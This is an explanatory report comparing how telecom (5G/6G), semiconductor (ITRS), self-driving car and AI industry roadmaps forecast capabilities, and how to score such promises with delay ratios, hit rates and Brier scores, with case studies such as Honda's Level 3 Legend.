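# How well industry roadmaps forecast the capabilities that arrived: telecom, self-driving cars and AI

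## What industry roadmaps are and who writes them

An industry roadmap is a published plan of what a technology should be able to do by a given year. Firms use roadmaps to time their investments, and governments use them to plan radio spectrum, road rules or research budgets. The chip, mobile, car and artificial intelligence (AI) industries all make dated public promises of this sort, though in very different ways.

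In September 2015 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, set out what 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, should be for. The uses in ITU's *IMT Vision* (2015) included remote surgery and self-driving cars. 5G went on sale in 2019. The South Korean operator SK Telecom (2023) later wrote in a white paper that 5G had lacked a "killer service", meaning one attractive enough to sell the network by itself, and listed remote surgery and autonomous driving among the uses that had not become mainstream.

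This report examines which of the capabilities that industries promised arrived, when, and in what form. As the 5G example shows, a capability is different from a promised use. A short delay on the radio link is a capability, while remote surgery is a use that the capability was supposed to make possible, and one can arrive without the other. A vision document describes future uses and the capabilities that its writers think those uses need. A requirement roadmap sets the performance that the technology must reach by stated dates.

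### How a mobile generation is made

ITU calls 5G IMT-2020 and 6G IMT-2030, where IMT stands for International Mobile Telecommunications. For each generation, ITU writes a vision and then turns it into minimum requirements. An industry partnership called 3GPP writes the technical specifications, and operators buy equipment and build networks.

Work on 5G began in early 2012, and the vision followed in 2015. ITU grouped the uses into three scenarios. Enhanced mobile broadband was a faster version of what phones already did. Massive machine-type communications meant very large numbers of cheap devices, each sending a little data. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) was for factory control, transport safety and remote surgery. Latency is the delay between sending and receiving data. ITU then gave values for eight key capabilities, including a peak data rate of up to 20 gigabits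 per second and up to a million connected devices per square kilometre.

ITU described these values as "only targets for research and investigation", open to revision, and did not expect every network to include every feature. It was firmer about the schedule. It would complete the standard no later than 2020, and it expected deployment from that year onwards. This gave 5G five years, whereas 3G had taken 15 years from the first study question to the specifications and 4G had taken nine years from vision to standard.

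The minimum requirements do a narrower job than the vision. They fix what a candidate radio technology has to achieve before ITU will accept it as 5G. ITU's experts drafted them in February 2017, and ITU issued the final report that November. The draft, ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), contains 13 of them, and the peak data rate is a good one to take apart. ITU defines it as the highest rate that a single device could receive under ideal conditions, with no errors and with all the usable radio resources to itself. For one frequency band the formula is

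R = W × SE

where R is the peak rate, W is the bandwidth (the width of the slice of spectrum in use) and SE is the peak spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second that the system gets out of each hertz of bandwidth. The draft asks for an R of 20 gigabits per second and an SE of 30. Dividing one by the other gives a bandwidth of about 670 megahertz. But the draft obliges a technology to support only 100 megahertz in general, and up to 1 gigahertz in the higher frequency bands. At 100 megahertz the same efficiency yields 3 gigabits per second. The efficiency figure, in turn, assumes eight parallel data streams to one device.

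A second requirement in the same draft, the "user experienced data rate," is closer to what a customer would notice. It is the speed that 95 percent of users exceed, and the target in dense cities is 100 megabits per second, one two-hundredth of the peak rate. The 1-millisecond latency requirement for URLLC is an ideal-case number like the peak rate, since it covers only the radio link with a single user on it. ITU wrote that it did not intend the requirements to describe performance in actual deployments.

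The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) brings together seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America. Its member companies, including equipment makers and the operators that buy from them, supply the proposals, a process 3GPP calls "contribution-driven". In December 2017 3GPP finished the first 5G specifications, a "non-standalone" version in which the 5G radio relies on an existing 4G network. In June 2018 3GPP (2018) announced the "standalone" version, which lets an operator build 5G independently. Neither version was quite ready to use when it was announced, because the formal definitions of the messages that phones and networks exchange were not yet frozen. 3GPP froze them in March 2018 for the first version and September 2018 for the second, and expected the first networks to use the September text.

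According to 3GPP (2020), the partnership submitted its complete 5G proposal to ITU in June 2019, with its own assessment of how the technology met the requirements. Fifteen independent groups then examined the candidates until February 2020 and raised no concerns about the 3GPP submissions. In November 2020 ITU (2020) announced that three technologies had passed, two from 3GPP and one from an Indian standards body. ITU published the standard in February 2021, well over a year after operators began selling 5G.

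Such an evaluation is done largely on paper. In *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, Hyunjoong Lee, a Samsung engineer who chairs the ITU group that coordinates the 6G process, lists the methods for the next round: computer simulation, mathematical analysis and inspection of the proposal's design. None involves measuring a live network. Lee also gives the 6G timetable, which follows the same sequence as 5G. ITU published the framework in 2023, will accept candidate technologies from February 2027 and plans to finish the specifications by June 2030.

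The requirements come in between. ITU's experts agreed on a draft in February 2026, with 20 requirements instead of 13, and sent it to the parent study group for approval at a meeting scheduled for 1 December 2026. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) keeps the old caveat that the requirements do not "guarantee real-world deployment performance".

### Chips, cars and AI companies

The chip industry comes closest to the telecom model. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, engineers from competing manufacturers, their suppliers and research institutes jointly wrote what became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, backed by industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its tables listed the values that chips and manufacturing processes would need to reach, year by year, up to about 15 years ahead. No outside body certified chips against these values. The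 main readers were the industry's suppliers, who needed to know early what their customers would want.

Carmakers and the technology companies that entered their business have no such common document. Each firm makes its own announcements, in press releases, on stage or in investor calls, and chooses its own words for what the car will do. They do share a vocabulary from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, which divides driving automation into six levels according to how the system and the person split the work. The definitions below follow SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

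| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, one of the two | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
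| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Can be a passenger |
| 5, full automation | Drives wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could | Can be a passenger |

SAE calls the "set conditions" the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and roads in which a system is designed to work, or its operating conditions for short. SAE International points out that shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature below Level 5 therefore needs both its level and its operating conditions.

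Manufacturers assign the SAE level to their own features, based on how they designed the feature and what they tell the user to do, so a level is no evidence that the feature works well. SAE sets no performance requirements or dates. It also discourages the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", which companies tend to use in their announcements.

AI companies have neither a joint roadmap nor an agreed scale. They publish looser material: essays by chief executives, interviews, and planning statements that describe the systems a company expects to build and the precautions it means to take. This report uses "laboratory roadmap" to mean a dated public statement of this kind about what a company's systems will be able to do or how the company will make them safe.

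In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A large language model is trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any current model can do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These laboratories are large businesses with products and customers. An AI agent is a system, now usually a language model with access to tools, that works towards a goal over many steps. It might run code, read the error message, change the code and try again without anyone directing each step.

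Companies measure AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the boldest promises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which no benchmark defines. AGI is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, but companies define it differently, and no outside body decides when a system has met the definition.

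### Precision and accountability

Who needs the document probably explains much of the difference in precision. A phone from one manufacturer has to work with a base station from another, in any country, so telecom engineers have to agree on numbers before anyone can build. Chip makers similarly depend on suppliers who need years to develop a new machine. Carmakers can put automated cars on the road, and AI companies can release models, without agreeing on anything with their rivals. Their statements about the future go mostly to investors, customers, possible recruits and governments, and a date and a striking description are enough for them.

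The telecom documents are the most precise of the four, but it is hard to say who is accountable for them. ITU owns no networks and hospitals perform the surgery, so when a promised use fails to appear, nobody in particular has broken a promise. SK Telecom attributed most of the missing uses to a mix of device limits, immature technology, weak demand and regulation, most of which no mobile operator controls. The chip roadmap also had many authors, so no one person was responsible for a missed value.

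With cars and AI, by contrast, a named executive makes the statement and also runs the company that is supposed to deliver, so it is clear whom to ask. It is harder to establish what the person promised. "Self-driving" could mean Level 2 or Level 5, on one stretch of motorway or everywhere. An essay about powerful AI may give a year but qualify it heavily, or present it as a personal guess that does not bind the company.

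Formal penalties have so far been for claims about products already on sale. In August 2023 South Korea's competition regulator fined SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus a total of 33.5 billion won (about $25 million) for exaggerating 5G speeds to customers, not for claims about surgery or cars (IEEE ComSoc, 2023, *South Korea government fines mobile carriers $25M for exaggerating 5G speeds*).

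## Target or forecast: the chip industry's roadmap

It is hard to hold anyone to a statement about the future without knowing whether it was a target, a forecast, a scenario or a commitment. "Robotaxis in ten cities by 2027" could be any of these. A head of engineering who says it to her staff is setting a target, a value that people agree to work towards. She may expect 2029 and still choose 2027, because a later date would slip too. An analyst who puts the same words in a market report is making a forecast, a statement of what he expects to happen. A city planner who writes "suppose regulators approve driverless cars next year; then robotaxis in ten cities by 2027" is describing a scenario, one course that events could take if certain assumptions hold. A company that signs contracts to start service in ten cities by 2027 has made a commitment, a promise to do something largely in its own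 power.

The four come apart when the date passes. Suppose that 2027 ends with robotaxis in only four cities.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker means | What the shortfall shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target | We will work towards this | The team fell short, though the goal may have been sensible |
| Forecast | I expect this to happen | The forecast was wrong |
| Scenario | This could happen if the assumptions hold | Little, unless the assumptions did hold |
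| Commitment | We will do this | The company broke its promise |

A forecast states what the speaker believes will happen. A target only hints at it, since few people aim for what they think is impossible, but the target doesn't show how far it is from what they expect. The chip industry's roadmap is a good place to test the distinction because its editors explained what the numbers were for and most of the dates have passed.

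### Filling in the tables

The roadmap grew out of planning workshops that US chip makers held in 1987 and 1988 for SEMATECH, their joint research consortium. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) describes the early years from inside the consortium. In 1991 a workshop of industry and government experts studied whether the United States could have a 0.12-micron manufacturing process by 2000, which was plainly a target because it was "ahead of current forecasts". The US industry association produced national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, and the first full international edition, the ITRS, came out in 1999.

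For ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), 839 volunteers, more than half of them from chip makers, worked in 12 groups, each covering a field such as design or lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon). A central committee drew up master tables of headline values, including line widths, clock speed and power, and the groups worked out what their fields would need to meet them. If the committee brought a value forward by a year, the table rows that depended on it also moved by default.

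The committee based the headline values partly on keeping up the industry's historical rate of progress. It described them as a "top-down business incentive" to balance the specialist groups' tendency to be conservative, so the groups would presumably have chosen less ambitious values on their own.

The colour of each value showed how much confidence the experts had in it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew a manufacturable solution. Engineers called the place where the red began the "Red Brick Wall", and in 2001 most of it lay within five years. Red could mean that the experts expected to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, or that they expected never to reach it. The editors warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain regardless of its colour.

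Ten years later, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition* (2011) stated even more explicitly that the roadmap was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. Its red numbers were warnings, not targets, and taking part did not commit companies to anything. But it also allowed readers to use the other values as a guide to forecasting, and the 2001 foreword had promised a document that "predicts the main trends" for 15 years ahead.

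The final edition, ITRS (2015), started from products such as smartphones and data centres and worked back to the chips they would need. Its successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, introduces the IRDS as "a set of predictions". Gargini, who chairs the IRDS, also sat on the ITRS committee that played down forecasting in 2011. Readers can treat white cells as close to forecasts and red cells as problems for researchers to solve.

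### Clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by its clock, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps a second. Until 2000 the roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with each generation of chips, or grow 41% a year at two years a generation. About half of that growth came from faster transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The rest came from dividing the work into smaller steps that each took less time.

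By 2001 the steps could hardly get shorter. Kahng, a co-chair of the group that set the clock figures, explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group then cut the long-run growth rate three times. Growth at a yearly rate r multiplies speed by (1 + r)^10 over ten years, so even modest cuts to r make a large difference.

| Edition | Assumed growth per year | Growth over ten years | Reason for the rate |
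|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | 41% | about 31 times | Faster transistors and shorter steps |
| 2001 | 17% | about 4.8 times | Faster transistors only |
| 2007 | 8% | about 2.2 times | A limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011 | 4% | about 1.5 times | Current leaking through faster transistors |

Even after the first cut, the 2001 table listed 1.7 GHz for 2001, 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The early values were close to the speeds of the processors Intel sold, which reached 3.2 GHz in 2003 and 3.8 GHz in late 2004. Clock speeds then almost stopped rising. The 2011 edition restarted the series from 3.6 GHz in 2010, less than a third of the 2001 table's value for that year, and fast desktop processors in 2016 still ran at a little over 4 GHz.

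Heat was the reason. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why shrinking had been so cheap. Make a transistor smaller by a factor k in each direction and lower its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance falls by k and its speed rises by k, so its power falls by k². It also takes up k² less area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

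The rule depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink, but leakage ended those reductions. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it must also switch on at a lower voltage, which increases this leakage exponentially. Dennard's paper had already noted that this part of the transistor's behaviour would not scale. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate (the electrode that switches the transistor). By 2001 that layer was less than two nanometres thick, thin enough for electrons to pass through.

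The 2001 table showed the supply voltage of fast chips falling from 1.1 volts to 0.4 volts by 2016, but it levelled off near one volt. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one. A typical shrink reduces a transistor's dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, so twice as many fit into the same area and the heat per square millimetre doubles. Designers who wanted extra speed often had to raise the voltage as well, and power rises with the square of the voltage (Naffziger, 2006).

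The 2007 revision was the first to treat power as a fixed limit, set at 130 watts because buyers would not pay to cool anything hotter. The new rate of 8% was a compromise. Kahng admits in a footnote that products were already visibly flattening, but the group kept a positive number because it felt that 0% would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. To fit 8% under the power limit, it also had to assume a "magic" 5% reduction each year in how much of the chip was switching. This is direct evidence that the group deliberately set the 2007 figure above the trend it could see.

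### Were the readers misled?

The earlier figures can largely be defended as targets, since the editors flagged them as such. In the 2001 edition, the editors calculated that within 15 years fast processors would use 25 times the power their packages could handle, and they listed this as a challenge for designers. The 28.8 GHz figure depended on someone finding a way to save that much power, and nobody did.

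A researcher later wrote to several industry insiders, asking whether the 2007 revision showed a failure to predict or only the end of some very ambitious targets. Dennard replied that he could not "comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard's answer explains the habit of optimism well, since people had often wrongly announced the end of the trend. But it doesn't apply well to clock speeds, which did not reach 10 GHz even though the number of components kept growing after 2005.

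The objection to this defence is that people based their plans on the roadmap's numbers. According to Spencer and Seidel, many organisations used the roadmap to set their development plans and investment priorities, the US government used it to decide what research to fund, and SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan. Kahng adds that funding agencies around the world did the same. The clock figure also affected other goals in the roadmap. Once the design group lowered it in 2007, the transistor group could relax its own goal from 17% to 13% a year, which made leakage easier to control. Until then, one group had been asking for faster and leakier transistors to reach a clock speed that chip makers were no longer pursuing.

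Both sides have a point, because they describe different readers. A specialist who knew the colours and footnotes could see how little support the figures in the later columns had, but someone who saw a single figure in a funding proposal, introduced by "According to the ITRS", could not.

### Light, wafers and stacked memory

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The 2001 ITRS expected the industry to move from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light. It then expected ordinary optical methods to fall short at the 45-nanometre generation, which it placed in 2010. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, was one candidate to replace them. The trade site Design & Reuse reported that the 2001 edition had kept this sequence, and that most of the "red" problems of 1999 remained unsolved, with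 some pushed back by a year or more.

Chip makers skipped the 157-nanometre step and kept using 193-nanometre light, putting water between the lens and the silicon and printing each layer in several passes. The 2011 ITRS put EUV in memory production in 2013 and processor production in 2015. It called EUV "the official hope of the industry" and listed what was still missing, including strong enough light sources and defect-free masks. The same edition included a scenario, modelled by a consultancy, in which EUV slipped from 2015 to 2017 and the most complex processors needed nearly 80 masks instead of 65. Samsung did not begin making processors with EUV until late 2018, TSMC followed in 2019, and EUV memory chips arrived around 2020.

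This was an old pattern in lithography. Planners in 1987 had considered X-rays for 0.35-micron chips, and in 1994 the industry decided to extend the use of its existing light source instead. Engineers seem to have found it easier to imagine the next tool than to predict how much further they could improve the current one.

EUV arrived late, but the 450-millimetre wafer was never adopted. Wafers are the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips, and a larger disc lowers the cost of each chip. The 2001 roadmap put the move from 300 to 450 millimetres in about 2013. Allan (2010), summarising the 2009 edition, gave 2014 to 2016. The 2011 edition gave 2015 to 2016 and described the timing as "fundamentally unchanged", although the plan no longer included the joint pilot line once scheduled for 2012. By then, five companies, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, had announced a $4.4 billion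 programme. They had committed money, but the production date was still a target and also depended on equipment makers. Interest faded within a few years, the programme wound down, and the most advanced factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

The roadmap also erred by underestimating progress in flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. For years, makers fitted more flash on a chip by shrinking the cells. The flash entry among the roadmap's "grand challenges" in 2001 was about thinner insulating layers, but stacking the cells on top of one another mattered more. The 2011 edition gave 2016 as the year stacked flash would enter production, starting with about eight layers. Samsung began mass production in 2013 with 24 layers.

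The roadmap's accuracy on the FinFET depends on the edition. In this transistor, the channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides. The 2001 editors thought it might enter manufacturing by about 2007, and later editions postponed the date to 2015. Intel announced production in 2011, about four years after the first date and four years before the second.

### What a "node" measured

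The roadmap's forecasts were most accurate for line widths, but even these became hard to check. The industry used to label each generation, or "node", by a length that engineers could measure. The 2001 ITRS used the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next, so its "130-nanometre node" had a half-pitch of 130 nanometres. The label was already a poor guide to processors, whose transistor gates were only 65 nanometres long in 2001.

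Companies then began to announce new nodes by criteria of their own. The ITRS had stopped using the term "node" by 2011, because press releases about "node acceleration" often left the criterion undefined. In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, Chan, Kahng and colleagues show how far node names had diverged from actual dimensions. When they checked the roadmap's models against laboratory analyses of real chips, they had to reset the half-pitch of processors for 2013 to 40 nanometres, from the 27 given in the 2011 edition. The commercial name for the 2013 generation was "16/14 nanometre", and nothing on the chip had to be that size. A promise of "2-nanometre chips by 2025" is therefore partly about what a manufacturer will call its product.

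### Moore's law as a shared target

In 1994 many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel recall that the participants could not agree on how fast it would slow, so the coordinating committee assumed that it would continue. An assumption made for lack of agreement is a weak forecast, but it can still be a very useful target.

A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, chemicals, masks and measuring instruments from many different firms, all ready at about the same time. Suppliers have to deliver trial versions two to three years before production starts. A firm that develops its part on time while the others are late has spent its money too early. A common date lowers that risk, because each firm can invest expecting the others to do the same. Rivalry also pushes firms to keep to the date. The 2011 edition accepted that the roadmap was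 to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies had "benchmarked each other" against it.

Competition could make the dates too cautious, because a firm that knew the date its rivals were planning for had a good reason to try to beat it. The 1994 roadmap placed 0.13-micron memory chips in 2004, but the 2001 edition lists them as in production in 2001.

How much the roadmap contributed to Moore's law is uncertain. Moore published his observation in 1965, and the trend had run for more than 25 years before the first national roadmap, so the profits from smaller transistors gave chipmakers a strong motive even without one. The target also changed, with the 2001 ITRS defining the law as a doubling every 18 months and the 2011 edition as a doubling roughly every 24 months.

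Coordination works when progress depends on effort that firms are willing to make together. It could not reduce the heat from a 10 GHz processor, and it did not make 450-millimetre equipment worth paying for. After 2008 it also stopped delivering a full doubling of components with each generation. Chan and colleagues found that processor density had been growing by a factor of only about 1.6 per generation. The roadmap's 2013 edition made up the difference only in its model, by adding a term for savings that chip designers would have to find.

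## What counts as arrival, and how a promise is scored

A technology's arrival can have more than one date. 3GPP finished the first 5G specifications in December 2017, operators began selling 5G in 2019, and ITU published the standard in 2021. Anyone checking a promise about 5G has to decide which of these events counts as arrival.

Arrival has four stages. A capability is specified when someone has written down what it must do, in enough detail for others to build or test it. It is demonstrated when a working example does the job, even if only once and on a test site. It is offered when people outside the company can buy, lease or use it. It is in wide use when adoption passes a set threshold. The forecasting project TechCast, for example, forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies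 for a 20–30 Year Horizon*).

At each stage, a promise can come true on time, late, in a narrower form or not at all. EUV lithography arrived late, and the 450-millimetre wafer never arrived. Arrival in a narrower form is harder to judge because the product works, but only in some places or for some customers.

For lateness there is a simple measure, the delay ratio:

delay ratio = time from statement to arrival ÷ time the statement allowed

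A ratio of 1 means the technology arrived on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as promised. The 2011 chip roadmap allowed four years for EUV to reach processor production and it took seven, a ratio of 1.75. The same edition allowed five years for stacked flash memory and it took two, a ratio of 0.4. If a technology has not arrived, its ratio is a minimum that rises each year. The 2001 roadmap allowed 12 years for 450-millimetre wafers, which have still not arrived after 25, so their ratio is at least 2.1.

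### Honda's Level 3 car

On 8 June 2017 Honda's president, Takahiro Hachigo, said in a speech that the company was "going to realize automated driving technologies for use on highways in 2020", according to the summary in Honda (2017). One function would let the driver stop watching the road in congested traffic, as Level 3 allows. Honda was also "striving" for a car that changed lanes without a command from the driver, and for Level 4 technology in personal cars by around 2025. In the terms used for the chip roadmap, the 2020 promise sounds like a commitment and the other two like targets.

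The press version was broader. Automotive Testing Technology International (2017) described an earlier plan for Honda and Acura cars with "highly automated freeway driving capability (SAE Level 3) by 2020" and did not mention congestion.

Japan's transport ministry approved Honda's Legend saloon on 11 November 2020, the first approval of a Level 3 car anywhere (MLIT, 2020). The government's joint roadmap with industry aimed to have Level 3 cars on the market for expressways by around 2020, so it had its own reason to hurry. Parliament had changed the vehicle law in 2019, and the ministry wrote the safety standards in March 2020. Honda (2020) then said sales would start before the end of March 2021.

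Honda began leasing the car on 5 March 2021. It limited production to 100 cars, for Japan only, at a list price of 11 million yen, or about $100,000 (Honda, 2021). The Level 3 function, Traffic Jam Pilot, let the driver watch television on the navigation screen while it drove the car in its lane. The car could also change lanes by itself on an expressway once the driver switched that function on, but this was driver assistance, which the driver had to supervise.

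In slides for a Japanese government working group, Honda (2024) listed the operating conditions of Traffic Jam Pilot. It worked on expressways and connected motor roads, but not on sharp curves, at toll gates or where no barrier separated the two directions of traffic. The lane had to be congested or nearly so, with vehicles in front and behind keeping to its centre. Heavy rain, snow, thick fog or low sun could prevent the system from working by interfering with its sensors. It could start only below about 30 km/h, and then worked at speeds up to about 50 km/h.

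Honda had given itself 1,302 days, from the speech to the last day of 2020, but took 1,366 days to reach the first leases.

| Stage | What happened | When | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Reporters tried automated motorway driving on a closed course | June 2017 | About 0 |
| Specified | The ministry wrote safety standards for automated cars | March 2020 | About 0.8 |
| Approved for sale | The ministry approved the Legend | 11 November 2020 | 0.96 |
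| Offered to customers | Honda began leasing the car | 5 March 2021 | 1.05 |
| Widely used | Never, with 100 cars planned | None | None |

So Honda was early, slightly late or unsuccessful, depending on the stage. Most readers would probably take a carmaker's promise to mean the offered stage, which Honda reached 64 days late. In a 2021 list of failed self-driving predictions, Gizmodo Australia congratulated the company on being only three months late.

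That praise is fair for the date, but the deadline depends on how the promise is read. Honda said "in 2020", while the press wrote "by 2020", which could mean before the year began. A deadline at the end of 2019 would have allowed 936 days and raised the ratio to 1.46. The start date matters less. Honda had already announced its highway plan before the June speech, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2017). If Honda first made the promise a year earlier, the ratio drops from 1.05 to 1.04, because the same 64-day delay is divided by a longer promised wait.

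Whether the car was narrower than promised depends on whose description is used. Honda had said from the start that drivers could look away only in congestion, so the Legend did roughly what the speech described, though the speech mentioned no speed limit. Anyone who had read about Level 3 freeway driving in Honda and Acura cars would have been disappointed, since Acura is the brand Honda sells in North America.

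Honda had not promised wide use, and wide use did not follow. NDTV reported at the launch that the company had no plans to increase production or sales. Three months later, Carscoops' *Death of JDM Honda Odyssey Won't Impact US-Spec Model* (2021) reported that Honda was dropping the Legend in Japan because it was closing the factory, as it had announced in 2017.

### Hit rates and the Brier score

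Writing a resolution criterion when the promise is made avoids such arguments. Honda's might have read, "By 31 December 2020, a member of the public can buy or lease a new Honda that the Japanese government has approved for Level 3." That statement turned out false, but it would have been true if it had required only the approval.

Once each forecast has a criterion, the simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. It ignores how confident the forecaster was and how hard the forecasts were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that a forecaster who was right half the time did well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. He adds that anyone can raise their hit rate by making only easy forecasts, such as that the world's population will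 exceed five billion in ten years.

The Brier score takes confidence into account. The forecaster gives each event a probability p between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that four promises fall due this year and two come true.

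| Forecaster | Probability for the two that came true | Probability for the two that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 90% | (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81) ÷ 4 = 0.41 |
| Fence-sitter | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Well-informed analyst | 80% | 30% | (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 4 = 0.065 |

The enthusiast scores worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. Squaring the differences also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

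But the Brier score needs probabilities, and roadmaps and company announcements hardly ever give them. The colours in the chip roadmap came closest, but they had no percentages attached. Brier scores for hard and easy questions also aren't comparable. Muehlhauser notes that people who forecast sport or the weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because they have more data.

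### How the record gets distorted

A fair test collects all the statements from a source before checking any of them. The writer of the Gizmodo list of failed predictions, which includes robotaxis and driverless Lyft rides, instead chose examples knowing how they had turned out. Muehlhauser found the same habit on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting. Believers list a few predictions that look prescient, and sceptics list a few that failed badly. Even a fair test misses the technologies that nobody predicted, and Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes.

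Vague forecasts also distort the record, because they cannot be proved wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a figure for "reliable", a grader could defend almost any verdict. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 could be proved wrong. Researchers usually have to discard the vague forecasts, so hit rates describe only the specific ones.

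Some graders also choose how to interpret a forecast after the event. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, found that 41% of forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation to grade. One 1964 forecast expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka fits that description but dates from 1942, so the graders assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast.

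The temptation to score generously is strongest when people grade themselves. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a futurist puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67% and reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. An outside grader, Luu, gave the physicist and futurist Michio Kaku 3%. The scores are for different people, so the gap proves little about any of them, but it is wide enough to make self-assessment suspect. Open Philanthropy staff who make predictions about grants typically score their own. Partial credit also leaves room for judgement. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, scores its own past forecasts at 53% without partial credit and 66% with it.

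### What studies of old forecasts found

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

The largest samples come from one consultancy, The Tauri Group, later called Bryce Space and Technology. In 2012 Carie Mullins led a study for the US Defense Department, in which her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to verify 1,055 (New Space Economy, *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*, 2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article Mullins co-wrote, came from the same line of work.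 In 2018 Mullins studied forecasts of ten years or more, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covering economics, population and energy as well as technology.

This group counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, which means a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Honda's car would pass with a ratio of 1.05 but fail with 1.46, and stacked flash would fail with 0.4.

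Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior Army scientists grade them. A forecast counted as true if someone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, was selling it, or had put it into use, even experimentally.

| Study | Forecasts graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Under 50% |
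| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts over short and long periods | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 435, for 10 years or more ahead | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | 76% |

Differences in the scoring rules probably explain much of the range from 14% to 76%. Kott and Perconti accepted a tested system, which is close to the demonstrated stage, because armies often leave a working weapon in development until they need it. They also did not penalise early arrival. Their total depends on the method of counting. Averaging the grades gives 76%, and counting every statement that was at least half true gives 81%. Counting every statement that pointed to a promising area of research gives 89%, but almost any forecast would pass that test.

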